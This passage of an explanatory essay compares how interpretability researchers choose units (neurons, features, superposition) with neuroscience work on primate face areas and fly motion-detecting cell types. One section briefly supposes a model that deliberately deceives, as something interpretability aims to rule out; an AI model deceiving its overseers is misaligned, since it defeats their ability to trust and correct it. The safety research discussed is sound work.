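# Superposition versus anatomical localization as a starting point for reverse engineering

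## What a unit of analysis is and why brains and networks are compared

Reverse engineering means working out how something works by studying the finished object. Engineers do this with a rival's engine, and programmers do it with software whose source code they lack. Neuroscientists attempt something similar with brains, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt it with artificial neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. These networks are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. Their designers choose the training data and how the operations are arranged, but a training procedure sets the numbers (called weights or parameters) that determine what the operations compute. The designers therefore end up with a working network but no description of how it works.

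*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the object into simpler parts, describing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those descriptions. If a test fails, the researcher may have misdescribed a part or divided the object in the wrong places.

Units of analysis are the parts a researcher divides a system into to explain it. A mechanic explains an engine in terms of pistons and valves. Somebody who sawed the same engine into one-centimetre cubes would also have a complete set of parts, each with a definite position. But most cubes would contain pieces of different components, and no short sentence would describe what any of them does. Much interpretability research starts from the worry that a network's most obvious parts are more like these cubes than like pistons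 and valves.

Artificial networks are compared with brains partly because their inventors borrowed loosely from the brain, including the word "neuron", and partly because researchers study the two in similar ways. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens research that looks only at a model's answers to behavioural psychology, and traces mechanistic interpretability, which studies the model's internals, to neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* calls the field a sort of connectomics (the mapping of all the connections in a nervous system) for artificial systems. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends borrowing concepts that neuroscientists have refined over generations, including David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material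 that carries out the procedure. A good unit of analysis links the last two levels, because it is the physical thing that carries out one step of the procedure.

Researchers can also start from a concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it, without first dividing the network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as a separate approach, but it finds only what somebody thought to look for. They mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect.

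### The terms

A biological neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires electrical pulses. One in the visual cortex may fire when a bar of light has a certain tilt. An artificial neuron is a calculation that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an image classifier, a neuron may be active when the picture contains a curve. Neurons that calculate at the same stage form a layer, and a layer that detects curves may feed one that detects wheels. A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. A layer of 512 neurons turns each input into 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 512-dimensional space.

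Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. For example, one layer might record in the vector for "bank" that the previous word was "river", and a later layer might use that information. The transformer's feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, contain hidden units called MLP neurons, whose activations pass through a nonlinear function. One such neuron might be active on German text.

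A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction. The word "feature" is ambiguous and hard to define. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for the property of the input and for whatever inside the network represents that property, which philosophers distinguish as content and vehicle. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), found no definition that satisfied him. Counting every function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", while counting only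 properties that are meaningful to humans rules out features that people fail to understand.

Some layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the network's operations single out certain axes. For example, a function that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron separately, which can favor features that align with one neuron over features spread across many. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, because it could be rotated and the surrounding weights adjusted without changing the outputs. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that trained models depart from this theory.

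A privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature. Many artificial neurons are active for several seemingly unrelated things, such as cars and cats, which is called polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions overlap because they cannot all be at right angles to one another, just as three arrows on a flat sheet of paper cannot.

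Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, although people often confuse the two. Suppose that a layer of two neurons represents two features. The first feature increases both neurons' activations, and the second increases one activation and decreases the other. Both neurons respond to both features, but the layer has as many dimensions as features, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features completely. If the layer represented three features, which would be superposition, no rotation could give each feature its own axis.

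Mixed selectivity is the closest biological analogue to polysemanticity. A neuron in the brain has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of task variables. For example, it might fire for a certain picture only while the animal has to remember the order of several pictures.

### The argument that networks are harder

The case for thinking that superposition puts interpretability at a disadvantage runs as follows.

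1. Organisms have parts that researchers can identify before they know what the parts do.
2. A trained network has no parts that are sure to match its features.
3. So interpretability researchers must first discover their units.
4. To that extent their task is harder than the neuroscientist's.

These steps have different owners, and none of the people below makes the whole argument.

Biologists largely treat the premise about organisms as a working assumption. In a 2022 review, Hongkui Zeng calls cell types "the basic functional units of an organism" but acknowledges that they are hard to define and categorize. The Allen Institute's *A comprehensive parts list of the brain* describes how researchers there sorted nearly 24,000 cells from a mouse's brain into 133 types by which genes were active in each. They did not need to know what any of the cells does when a mouse sees or moves. Finding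 that out is a separate task, and the tools for matching activity patterns to genetically identified cell classes are recent, according to The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics*.

Quintin Pope extends the point to whole regions in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrical current through certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding to the rat. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans ten years later, and the effect has been found in every vertebrate tested so far. These researchers used electrodes far larger than the circuits they were disturbing. Pope suspects that regional specialization helped, since knowing roughly what a region does narrows the guesses about its neurons. He offers this as one of several possible explanations, another being that the brain results are less impressive than they look.

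A neuron's position in a brain should indicate something about what it does, because long connections use energy and space, and evolution therefore favoured keeping related computations close together. Ordinary artificial networks have no such constraint. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the neurons within a layer can be shuffled into any order without changing the network's behaviour, so a neuron's place in that order gives no hint of what it does.

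Anyone can list a network's neurons, layers and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in advance, but there is no assurance that the learned procedure divides into these parts. Sharkey and colleagues reject each candidate because single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of thing and whole layers are too coarse, while some representations seem to extend across more than one layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, still write that it is "not obvious" how best to decompose a network. They propose dividing the weights themselves, and in a small language model the pieces they found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

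Olah argues that researchers must identify a network's units before they can understand its weights. He compares the weights to the instructions of a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, so somebody reverse-engineering a program must first work out which stretches of memory make up one variable. Elhage and colleagues add that a decomposition into units helps only if researchers have a way to find it.

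Olah thinks a network is much harder to reverse-engineer, though perhaps not impossible, when its features don't line up with neurons. He is comparing it with a network whose features do line up, not with a brain. Pope compares networks with brains and finds the brain results surprisingly good. This makes him optimistic, because evolution made no effort to produce interpretable brains, so engineers who try to make networks interpretable should be able to do better.

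The argument is weakened by holding networks to a stricter standard than organisms. Organisms need only have identifiable parts, while networks must have parts that match features. Networks also meet the easier standard, since every neuron can be numbered. Brains may well fail the stricter one, as Sharkey and colleagues cite studies of biological neurons with several roles alongside the studies of artificial ones. This leaves only the comparative claim that the identifiable parts of a brain are a better guide to function than those of a network. That seems plausible for brain regions, because wiring takes up space and energy, but it is much less clear for single neurons.

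Williams and colleagues raise a different objection, that talk of discovering *the* units assumes a network has one true decomposition. Biologists don't assume this about organisms, which they study as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. On this view, researchers should judge a set of units by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Even if no single decomposition is correct, researchers still need to find units that serve their purpose, and individual neurons may not.

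### What a network offers that a brain does not

The main point on the other side comes from Olah's own essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), in which he observes that his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's and lists the reasons.

A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network without noise, for any number of inputs, and return to the same neurons the next day. The researcher can also read every connection and its strength, whereas a full wiring diagram of a brain would still leave out how strongly each connection excites or inhibits. Many image networks use the same weights at every position in the picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, at about a thousand. Researchers can silence a neuron, force it on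 or rewrite its weights. They can also start from random noise and adjust it until it strongly excites a chosen neuron, so whatever appears in the resulting image is there because it excited the neuron. Finally, they can all study the same network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell soon loses access to it, but anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can check the finding by Olah and his colleagues that neuron 4c:447 is a car detector.

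*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of Olah's keynote at the Cosyne conference, suggests that Olah had not changed his mind. He told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand the brain. The neuroscientist agreed with this part of the talk.

The items on the list make experiments easier to run, which speeds up all of the research, including the search for units, but researchers still have to choose the units. For example, a researcher can synthesize the image that most excites a combination of neurons, but has to specify the combination. The comparison of 150 million with a thousand is also based on a count of neurons in an image network, and the count of features in a language model looks very different.

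### Why the delay matters

Some interpretability researchers want to use their work to rule out behaviours, for example to show that a model will never deliberately deceive. Elhage and colleagues explain that being able to go through all of the model's features would help enormously with this. In a network with a privileged basis and no superposition, one could do so by going through the neurons, but with superposition the neurons don't provide a list of the features.

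Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this difficulty "blocked progress for a while" at Anthropic, the AI company he and Olah co-founded. Researchers there made progress by using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. With this method they found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about three per cent.

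He would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years of 2025. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. At Cosyne, Olah spoke of "two to three years" to influence how AI turns out. These are personal forecasts, but if they are even roughly right, spending a few years identifying the parts would use up most of the time available.

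### Four questions to ask of any unit

Calling a unit "natural" or "real" conflates several properties. A unit can have some of them without the others, so it helps to ask about each one separately.

1. Can researchers find it before they know its function? A mouse cell type passes, because gene activity identifies it. An artificial neuron passes too, which shows how little a pass is worth alone. For a direction in the residual stream somebody has to search, either with a concept in mind or by training another network, and Williams and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders return coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's settings.

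2. Does it recur across individuals or training runs? The reward regions recur from one vertebrate to another, so a finding in one animal is a lead in the next. Neuron 4c:447 is a car detector in every copy of one trained network. If somebody trained InceptionV1 again from a different random start, a car detector might well appear, but there would be no reason to expect it at number 447.

3. Does disturbing it change one thing? Olah cites work in which researchers removed certain features from a game-playing agent and left it blind to one kind of enemy, with its other skills intact. When silencing a unit damages five unrelated abilities, either the unit is a mixture or the five abilities share something that nobody has yet described.

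4. Do such units together account for the system? A perfect car detector explains very little of a classifier that also recognizes dogs and teapots. Bushnaq and colleagues build this demand into their method: their components must add up to the network's actual weights, and the output must survive the removal of whichever components an input does not need, in any combination. For anyone who hopes to rule a behaviour out, this question matters most, since the mechanism behind the behaviour could lie in whatever the units leave unexplained.

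## Face areas: starting from a brain region

The fusiform face area, which lies on the underside of the brain in a fold called the fusiform gyrus, is among the longest-studied brain regions. Neurologists already had a reason to look there, because damage to this part of the brain can leave people unable to recognize faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. But Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014) note in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* that such injuries often extend to neighbouring cortex and the wiring underneath, so it is hard to tell which lost tissue caused the deficit.

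### Finding the area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, looked for the region in healthy people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. They showed 15 people pictures of faces and common objects. In 12 of the 15, an area in the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active when they saw faces than when they saw objects.

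A single comparison like this proves little, because faces differ from household objects in many ways: they attract more attention, they belong to living things, and telling two apart requires fine distinctions within one category. So Kanwisher and colleagues used the first comparison only to locate the area in each person's brain, and then ran new tests on it. In five people it responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. In another five it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands, even when the participants had to do a matching task on both. Hands are alive and human, and the matching task requires attention and fine distinctions for both, so none of the rival explanations accounts for the difference.

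Strictly speaking, the fusiform face area cannot be identified before anyone knows its function. The fusiform gyrus is an anatomical landmark, but researchers draw the boundary of the face area within it by looking for a response to faces. They started from a concept, much as some interpretability researchers do. Their search led to one compact area in roughly the same place in most people, which nobody could have assumed in advance. Researchers who retrain an artificial network have no such fixed place to look.

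### From blood flow to single cells

An fMRI scan averages over hundreds of thousands of cells at a time, so it can't show whether the face area is a solid block of cells that prefer faces or a mixture of many kinds of cell in which face cells have a slight majority. Only electrodes can tell which, and most of the electrode work has been in monkeys.

Physiologists had known for decades that some cells in the monkey's temporal lobe respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. But they had found these cells in scattered clusters, making up no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the cells in any region. According to Caltech, Doris Tsao and her collaborators discovered in 2003 that monkeys also have regions that are most active when the animal is looking at a face. They named these regions face patches.

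Three years later Tsao's team used the scans to decide where to put the electrodes. They scanned two monkeys while the animals looked at 96 images, 16 each of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. They chose the most prominent patch, an area of about 16 square millimetres, lowered electrodes into it and showed the same images again. Of the cells that responded to any of the images, 97 per cent met the usual standard for face selectivity, a response to faces at least twice as strong as to other things. This figure includes some cells that faces suppressed. Counting only cells that faces excited, it was 90 per cent. The few other objects that excited the cells as a group were round, such as a clock and an apple.

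The scans had to come from the same animals as the recordings. The patch lay on the lip of a groove in the cortex in one monkey and at the bottom of the groove in the other, so an electrode placed in one using the other's coordinates could easily have missed. With that precaution, the result has held up well. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes recordings from two monkeys in which every visually responsive site in the sampled patches responded more to faces than to anything else.

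The responses of individual cells don't always match the response of their region this closely, and comparisons across the whole mouse cortex have found a much weaker match. Even in the face areas, knowing that a cell responds most to faces doesn't show what it represents about them. It could represent the presence of any face, the presence of a particular person, or a measurement such as the width of the jaw.

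### A code made of axes

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described faces in numbers. They took 200 photographs of faces and marked 58 landmarks on each by hand, such as points along the outline and the features. The positions of the landmarks gave the face's shape. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, which left the face's appearance without its shape, including its complexion. Finally, they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 25 directions in which shape varied most and the 25 in which appearance varied most.

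Together these make 50 numbers per face. Each face is a point in a 50-dimensional "face space" with the average face at its centre, and any point can be turned back into a realistic picture. Most of the dimensions have no everyday name. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, face width and eye height at once.

Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 faces at random from this space and showed each one several times, for 150 milliseconds, to two monkeys. They recorded 205 cells, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in a patch further forward. For each cell, they averaged the faces that had made it fire, which gives an arrow, called the cell's axis, from the average face towards the faces that make the cell fire most. Firing rose steadily along this axis but hardly changed in directions at right angles to it, however different the faces looked.

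A cell's firing depends on how far the face lies along the cell's axis, which is called the projection of the face onto that axis. In a made-up example with two dimensions instead of 50, the first dimension is the width of the face and the second is the darkness of the complexion, both measured from the average. Cell 1 has the axis (0.6, 0.8), and cell 2 has the axis (0.8, −0.6). The projection is found by multiplying each coordinate of the face by the matching number in the axis and adding the results. Each cell fires 10 times a second for the average face, plus 4 more times a second for every unit of projection.

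| Face | Projection on cell 1's axis | Cell 1 fires | Projection on cell 2's axis | Cell 2 fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 | 18 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 | 14 |
| B = (0, 2.5) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 18 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 4 |

Face A is wide and slightly dark. Face B has average width and is much darker. Cell 1 fires at the same rate for both, because they differ only along a direction that doesn't affect its firing, but Cell 2 fires at a different rate for each. Someone who knew both cells' axes and firing rates could calculate the two coordinates and draw the face.

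Chang and Tsao did the same with real cells. They used 1,999 of the faces to learn how firing relates to the 50 numbers, predicted the numbers for the remaining face from the cells' responses to it, and turned the prediction into a picture. The reconstructions strongly resemble the faces the monkeys saw. The method picked the right face out of 40 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

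The older view was that at least some of these cells stand for particular individuals. In the forward patch, a few cells respond to only a handful of faces, whichever way the head is turned. If such a cell stored one person's face, its firing should fall off in every direction as faces became less like that person. To test this, Chang and Tsao worked out a cell's axis while still recording from it, then synthesized faces that differed greatly but had the same projection on that axis. The cell responded to them almost identically. The selective cells could also be coding an axis if their firing rises sharply only near its far end, which few faces reach. This would also explain why the faces that excite one of these cells may look nothing alike.

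The axis model predicted 57 per cent of the variation in firing for faces it had not been fitted to, compared with 42 per cent for a model based on stored individuals. Because firing varies between showings of the same face, the most any model could have predicted was about 72 per cent.

A fifth of the predictable variation was still unexplained, so Tsao's statement, in Caltech's account, that the team had "discovered the full code for realistic facial identity" is too strong. A later experiment also raises questions about what an axis contains. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies in photorealistic pictures of macaques. Cells in two forward patches responded mostly to local features and showed very little selectivity for particular combinations. This fits an axis code, which adds up contributions.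 But Chang and Tsao's dimensions mostly spread across the whole face, while these cells seem to respond to smaller parts of it.

Either way, individual cells do not correspond to single dimensions. On average, a cell's firing varied significantly along about six of the 50 dimensions, so a researcher who tested one dimension at a time would call the cell mixed. This mixing does not require superposition, because 205 cells are more than enough to represent 50 dimensions without it. It is a separate question whether the cells' own axes are special or any other set of directions would serve as well, and researchers have since studied it in both brains and networks.

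### Disturbing the area

Recordings show what cells respond to, but not whether perception depends on them. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained monkeys to judge whether noisy images were faces, and passed small currents through clusters of cells while the animals decided. Stimulating face-selective sites strongly biased the monkeys towards answering "face", and the bias was larger at more selective sites. Stimulating other sites did not have this effect.

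Human patients can describe what changes when current is applied to a face area. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to locate the source of epileptic seizures, and doctors then pass current through them to map what the nearby tissue does. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that one patient, Ron Blackwell, was looking at a researcher when current reached two spots in his fusiform gyrus. "You just turned into somebody else," he said. Objects and body parts other than the face looked the same as before.

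Rangarajan and colleagues compared ten such patients, five with electrodes on the right side of the brain and five on the left. Both sides contained sites that responded selectively to faces. All five patients with right-sided electrodes saw faces change during stimulation (one said it was "almost like you were a cat"). None of the patients with left-sided electrodes did, although several saw sparkles or moving lights. Recordings alone would have made the left sites look as involved in face perception as the right ones.

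A site's selectivity is a poor guide to what stimulation will do there. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) stimulated 52 fusiform sites in another group of patients, some with electrodes on the right and some on the left. Faces became distorted at 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and at 3 of the 28 others. All nine sites were towards the back of the gyrus, and the three non-selective ones were right next to selective sites, which the current had probably reached. All but one of the patients who reported distortions had electrodes on the right, and the exception was left-handed. The patients reported informally at the bedside, and few sites were further forward, so the lack of distortions at those sites is weak evidence. Still, counting both sides of the brain, stimulation produced no reported change in faces at three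 quarters of the face-selective sites.

The effects also reach beyond faces. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (Moeller, Crapse and colleagues, 2017) found that stimulating monkeys' face patches strongly distorted their perception of faces and left their perception of many other objects unchanged, but altered how they perceived apples and cartoon houses. It even altered the perception of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch. An electrode excites every cell near its tip at once, which no real picture would do, so some odd effects are to be expected. The patch is certainly involved in seeing faces, but it is less clear that this is its only role.

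### How much of the area is about faces

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues challenged the idea that the brain represents faces only in a special region. They examined the pattern of activity across a broad stretch of temporal cortex instead of looking for the most active spot. The pattern distinguished faces from other categories even when they left out the parts that responded most strongly to faces. On this view, a face area is where the response to faces is strongest, but the surrounding cortex also carries information about them.

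Information that a scientist can extract from brain tissue may be of no use to the rest of the brain, since it could be a weak copy of information already in the face area. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with recordings from 357 sites in eight patients. They trained a program to tell faces from other things. When they withheld the sites that responded selectively to human faces, it succeeded reliably in only two of the eight patients. A program that selected a small subset of sites did as well as one that used them all. They concluded that any face information in the other sites is weak and mostly duplicates that in the selective sites. But they had only a few dozen sites per patient, and they concede that this may be too few to detect a weak signal spread over a wide area.

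The converse of Haxby's argument is that the face area may carry information about things other than faces. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, examined this using scans of four people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They broke down the activity of the fusiform face area into components that add together, each with its own map across the tissue, and kept the eight that appeared in all four people. The most consistent was for faces, and others were for bodies, animals, food and text.

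The components seem to differ in more than their degree of resemblance to a face. When Van Dyck and colleagues removed the response that all the components shared, the face-related and other components had almost nothing in common. Further evidence suggests that the extra components did not just come from stray tissue at the edges of the area. The voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) that preferred faces most strongly still carried several components, and the area contained distinct clusters for non-face features.

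This seems to conflict with the 97 per cent found in monkeys, but the two results can both be right. Tsao's team recorded from the middle of a patch and tested it with 96 pictures of single things, whereas van Dyck and colleagues used a fairly lenient boundary and thousands of cluttered scenes. Each of their voxels also averages over an enormous number of cells, so fMRI cannot show whether a voxel with several components contains several kinds of specialist cell or cells that are themselves mixed.

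The eight components accounted for about a third of the variation in the voxels' responses, so eight is not a count of everything the area represents. A larger set of components turned up less consistently from person to person. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) used the same collection of scans to study how many dimensions of activity in the visual cortex are reliable, whether or not anyone can interpret them. They looked for patterns of activity that returned when a person saw the same picture again, and tested them on pictures they had held back. The patterns grew steadily weaker down the list, with no point where they stopped. By the usual fit, the hundredth dimension carries roughly a fortieth of the variance of the tenth, and the thousandth carries roughly a fortieth of the variance of the hundredth.

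Gauthaman and colleagues found reliable signal extending into thousands of dimensions, many of which were shared between people once their brains had been aligned mathematically. Most of these dimensions are too faint to detect individually, so the researchers pooled neighbouring ones. Standard analyses detect only the strongest few. A map showing a face area, a body area and a place area may therefore be accurate and still leave out most of what the tissue reliably distinguishes.

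### What the location was worth

Tsao's team used the face patch to decide where to record. Physiologists who had recorded without first locating a patch found that at most 20 to 30 per cent of the cells in any area were face cells, whereas almost every responsive cell in the patch was one. Face areas can also be found in other brains. Most people have one in the same fold of the brain, monkeys have patches that are probably related to it, and any laboratory with a scanner can find the patches in its own animals.

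Nothing about the patch's position suggested that its cells measure distance along an axis, or which axes to try. Chang and Tsao borrowed their face space from computer vision. When they replaced it with an older set of face dimensions, calculated directly from the pixels, the predictable share of the firing fell from 57 per cent to about 30. Units from an artificial network that they had trained to recognize faces did no better. So the neuroscientists still had to search for the right directions, just as interpretability researchers do, although they could search within 16 square millimetres. Faces were also an unusually convenient subject, because they are so alike that 50 numbers describe one well. Choosing such numbers would be much harder for a region that responds to tools or places.

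## Fly motion vision: starting from cell types

Researchers have to measure responses to faces before they can draw the boundary of a face area. In the fruit fly's visual system, by contrast, anatomists had named and sketched the neurons that repeat behind every facet of the eye long before anyone could record from most of them. When researchers later recorded from these neurons, they found that the anatomists' divisions closely matched what the cells do.

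Those divisions are cell types, groups of neurons that resemble one another in some way that a researcher can check without knowing what they respond to. The oldest criterion is shape, meaning which layers a cell's branches reach and where they end. With an electron microscope, researchers can also group cells by their connections, meaning which other types a cell receives signals from and which it sends them to. Molecular biologists group cells by gene expression, meaning which genes are active in them. The three criteria may not produce the same groups.

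The fly's visual system suits this kind of sorting because it is repetitive. The eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and the tissue behind it forms matching columns. Many cell types have exactly one cell in every column, so an anatomist can see hundreds of examples of the same type in a single animal.

### Parts without a known function

*How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) reviews how physiologists worked out what two of these types, T4 and T5, are for. The neuroanatomists Cajal and Sánchez were the first to draw them. Later anatomists found four T4 cells and four T5 cells in each column, labelled a to d. Each of the four subtypes sends its output to a different layer of the lobula plate, a region further from the eye.

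Physiologists knew that large cells in the lobula plate respond to motion across wide stretches of the fly's view. Labelling recently active tissue had also shown that each direction of motion activates a different layer. This made T4 and T5 the obvious candidates for motion detectors, but the cells were too small for electrodes, and their function was still speculative in 2009.

Genetic engineering solved the problem. Geneticists have bred thousands of lines of flies in which an added gene is active only in chosen cells, often of a single type. Maisak and colleagues used such lines to give T4 and T5 cells a protein that lights up when the cell is active. When they showed the flies stripes moving in four directions, each layer of the lobula plate responded to a different direction. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. The eight subtypes therefore cover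 every combination of four directions and two kinds of edge.

Researchers can use the same lines to switch off a cell type. Blocking T4 cells removed responses to moving bright edges, both in the large lobula plate cells and in the flies' turning behaviour. Blocking T5 cells did the same for dark edges. With both types blocked, the large cells stopped responding to motion, and the flies no longer turned to follow moving surroundings. This test is far more selective than electrically stimulating the human face area, because researchers can block one cell type without blocking its neighbours.

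### From brightness to direction

A light receptor gives the same signal whichever way a bright bar moves past it, so a circuit has to compare signals from at least two points to detect the direction. *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* lists three elements common to all the proposed circuits: inputs from separate points, a difference in timing between them, and a nonlinear way of combining them. The combination has to be nonlinear because if the circuit simply added the inputs, the total over time would be the same for both directions.

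Hassenstein and Reichardt worked out one such circuit from how a beetle turned as it walked on a spherical maze. Their detector delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the signal from the next, so motion in the preferred direction produces a large response. Barlow and Levick, who studied the rabbit retina, proposed instead that a delayed signal from the opposite side suppresses the response to motion in the wrong direction. Borst and colleagues describe a model of T4 and T5 cells that combines the two mechanisms.

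In a simplified version, a T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives signals from three points, one above the other. The signal from a point is 1 during the time step when a bright spot is there, and 0 otherwise. A delayed signal is one step old. The cell's output is

middle × (1 + delayed low) ÷ (1 + delayed high)

so a spot that flashes only at the middle point produces an output of 1.

| Motion | Step | Spot is at | Middle | Delayed low | Delayed high | Output |
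|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up | 2 | middle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Up | 3 | high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 1 | high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 2 | middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Down | 3 | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spot visits the same three points both times, but the cell responds four times as strongly to upward motion.

The anatomy fits this scheme closely. An upward-preferring T4 cell gets its low input from a slow type called Mi9, its middle input mainly from two fast types, Mi1 and Tm3, and its high input from the slow Mi4, among others. None of these input cells prefers a direction, so the preference first appears in T4. A downward-preferring T4 cell receives input from the same types through the same number of synapses (the contacts between neurons), but with the low and high inputs swapped. Someone with the wiring diagram who also knew that the Mi9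 side enhances the response and the Mi4 side suppresses it could work out which direction each subtype should prefer.

How T4 cells carry out this computation is less certain. Calcium measurements in T4 cells showed both enhancement and suppression, but electrical recordings by Gruntman and colleagues showed no enhancement. In one proposed mechanism, Mi9 cells produce the enhancement, but silencing them made flies turn slightly more in response to bright edges, rather than less.

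### Matching types from one brain to another

A list of cell types from one fly is useful only if other flies have the same types. FlyWire, a map of all the neurons in one female fly's brain and the connections between them (a connectome), allowed a large test of this. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues counted 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). Schlegel, Yin and colleagues sorted over 96 per cent of the neurons into 8,453 types in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024).

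Schlegel and colleagues started from the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another fly's brain, whose makers had proposed 5,235 types based on shape. They treated each type as a prediction about the new brain. They aligned the two maps, used a program to score how closely neurons matched in shape, and checked the candidates by eye. They estimated that 99 per cent of the individual hemibrain neurons had a close counterpart in FlyWire.

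The types replicated less well. Only 56 per cent reappeared unambiguously, another 13 per cent reappeared after merging or splitting, and nearly a third could not be found again. The difficulty often came from sets of very similar types, whose boundaries seem to have varied from fly to fly.

Schlegel and colleagues therefore redefined a cell type as a group of neurons, each of which resembles a particular set of cells in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other cell in its own. Fly cell types thus recur across individuals partly by definition, but it was a discovery that so many neurons fit into such groups and that the connections between the groups also recur. If more than ten synapses join two types in one half of a brain, the same connection appears in another half more than 90 per cent of the time.

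Later maps suggest that the list of cell types is stabilizing. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and matched 97.5 per cent of its 166,691 neurons to types in earlier maps. It had to revise the types of only about 4 per cent of the FlyWire neurons. It also found 7,205 types that look the same in male and female brains and 445 that differ between the sexes or occur in only one. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) assigned types to about 13,000 neurons of a female nerve cord using only their pattern of connections, not their shape.

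However, the older catalogues had missed many cell types. In *Neuronal "parts list" and wiring diagram for a visual system* (2024), Matsliah, Yu and colleagues more than doubled the number of known types that lie entirely within the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye. Most of the new types have only 10 to 100 cells, too few for one in every column.

### Predicting responses from types

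If cell types are good units, a model built from them should behave like the fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network whose 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections copy the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly a neuron reacts, so they had to find those values by training the network.

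With a separate strength for every possible connection, the model would have had well over a million unknowns. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced this to 734 by assuming that cells of the same type are interchangeable. All cells of a type share one reaction speed and one resting voltage. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a factor shared by all connections from one cell type to another. So ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are twice as strong as five, in every column.

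They then trained the network to estimate motion in film clips. A second, smaller network turned the neurons' activity into the estimate, but it received the activity from only one moment at a time and so could not detect motion by itself. They did not use recordings from flies in the training. Because different settings might solve the task equally well, they trained 50 versions and compared them with the results of 26 published studies.

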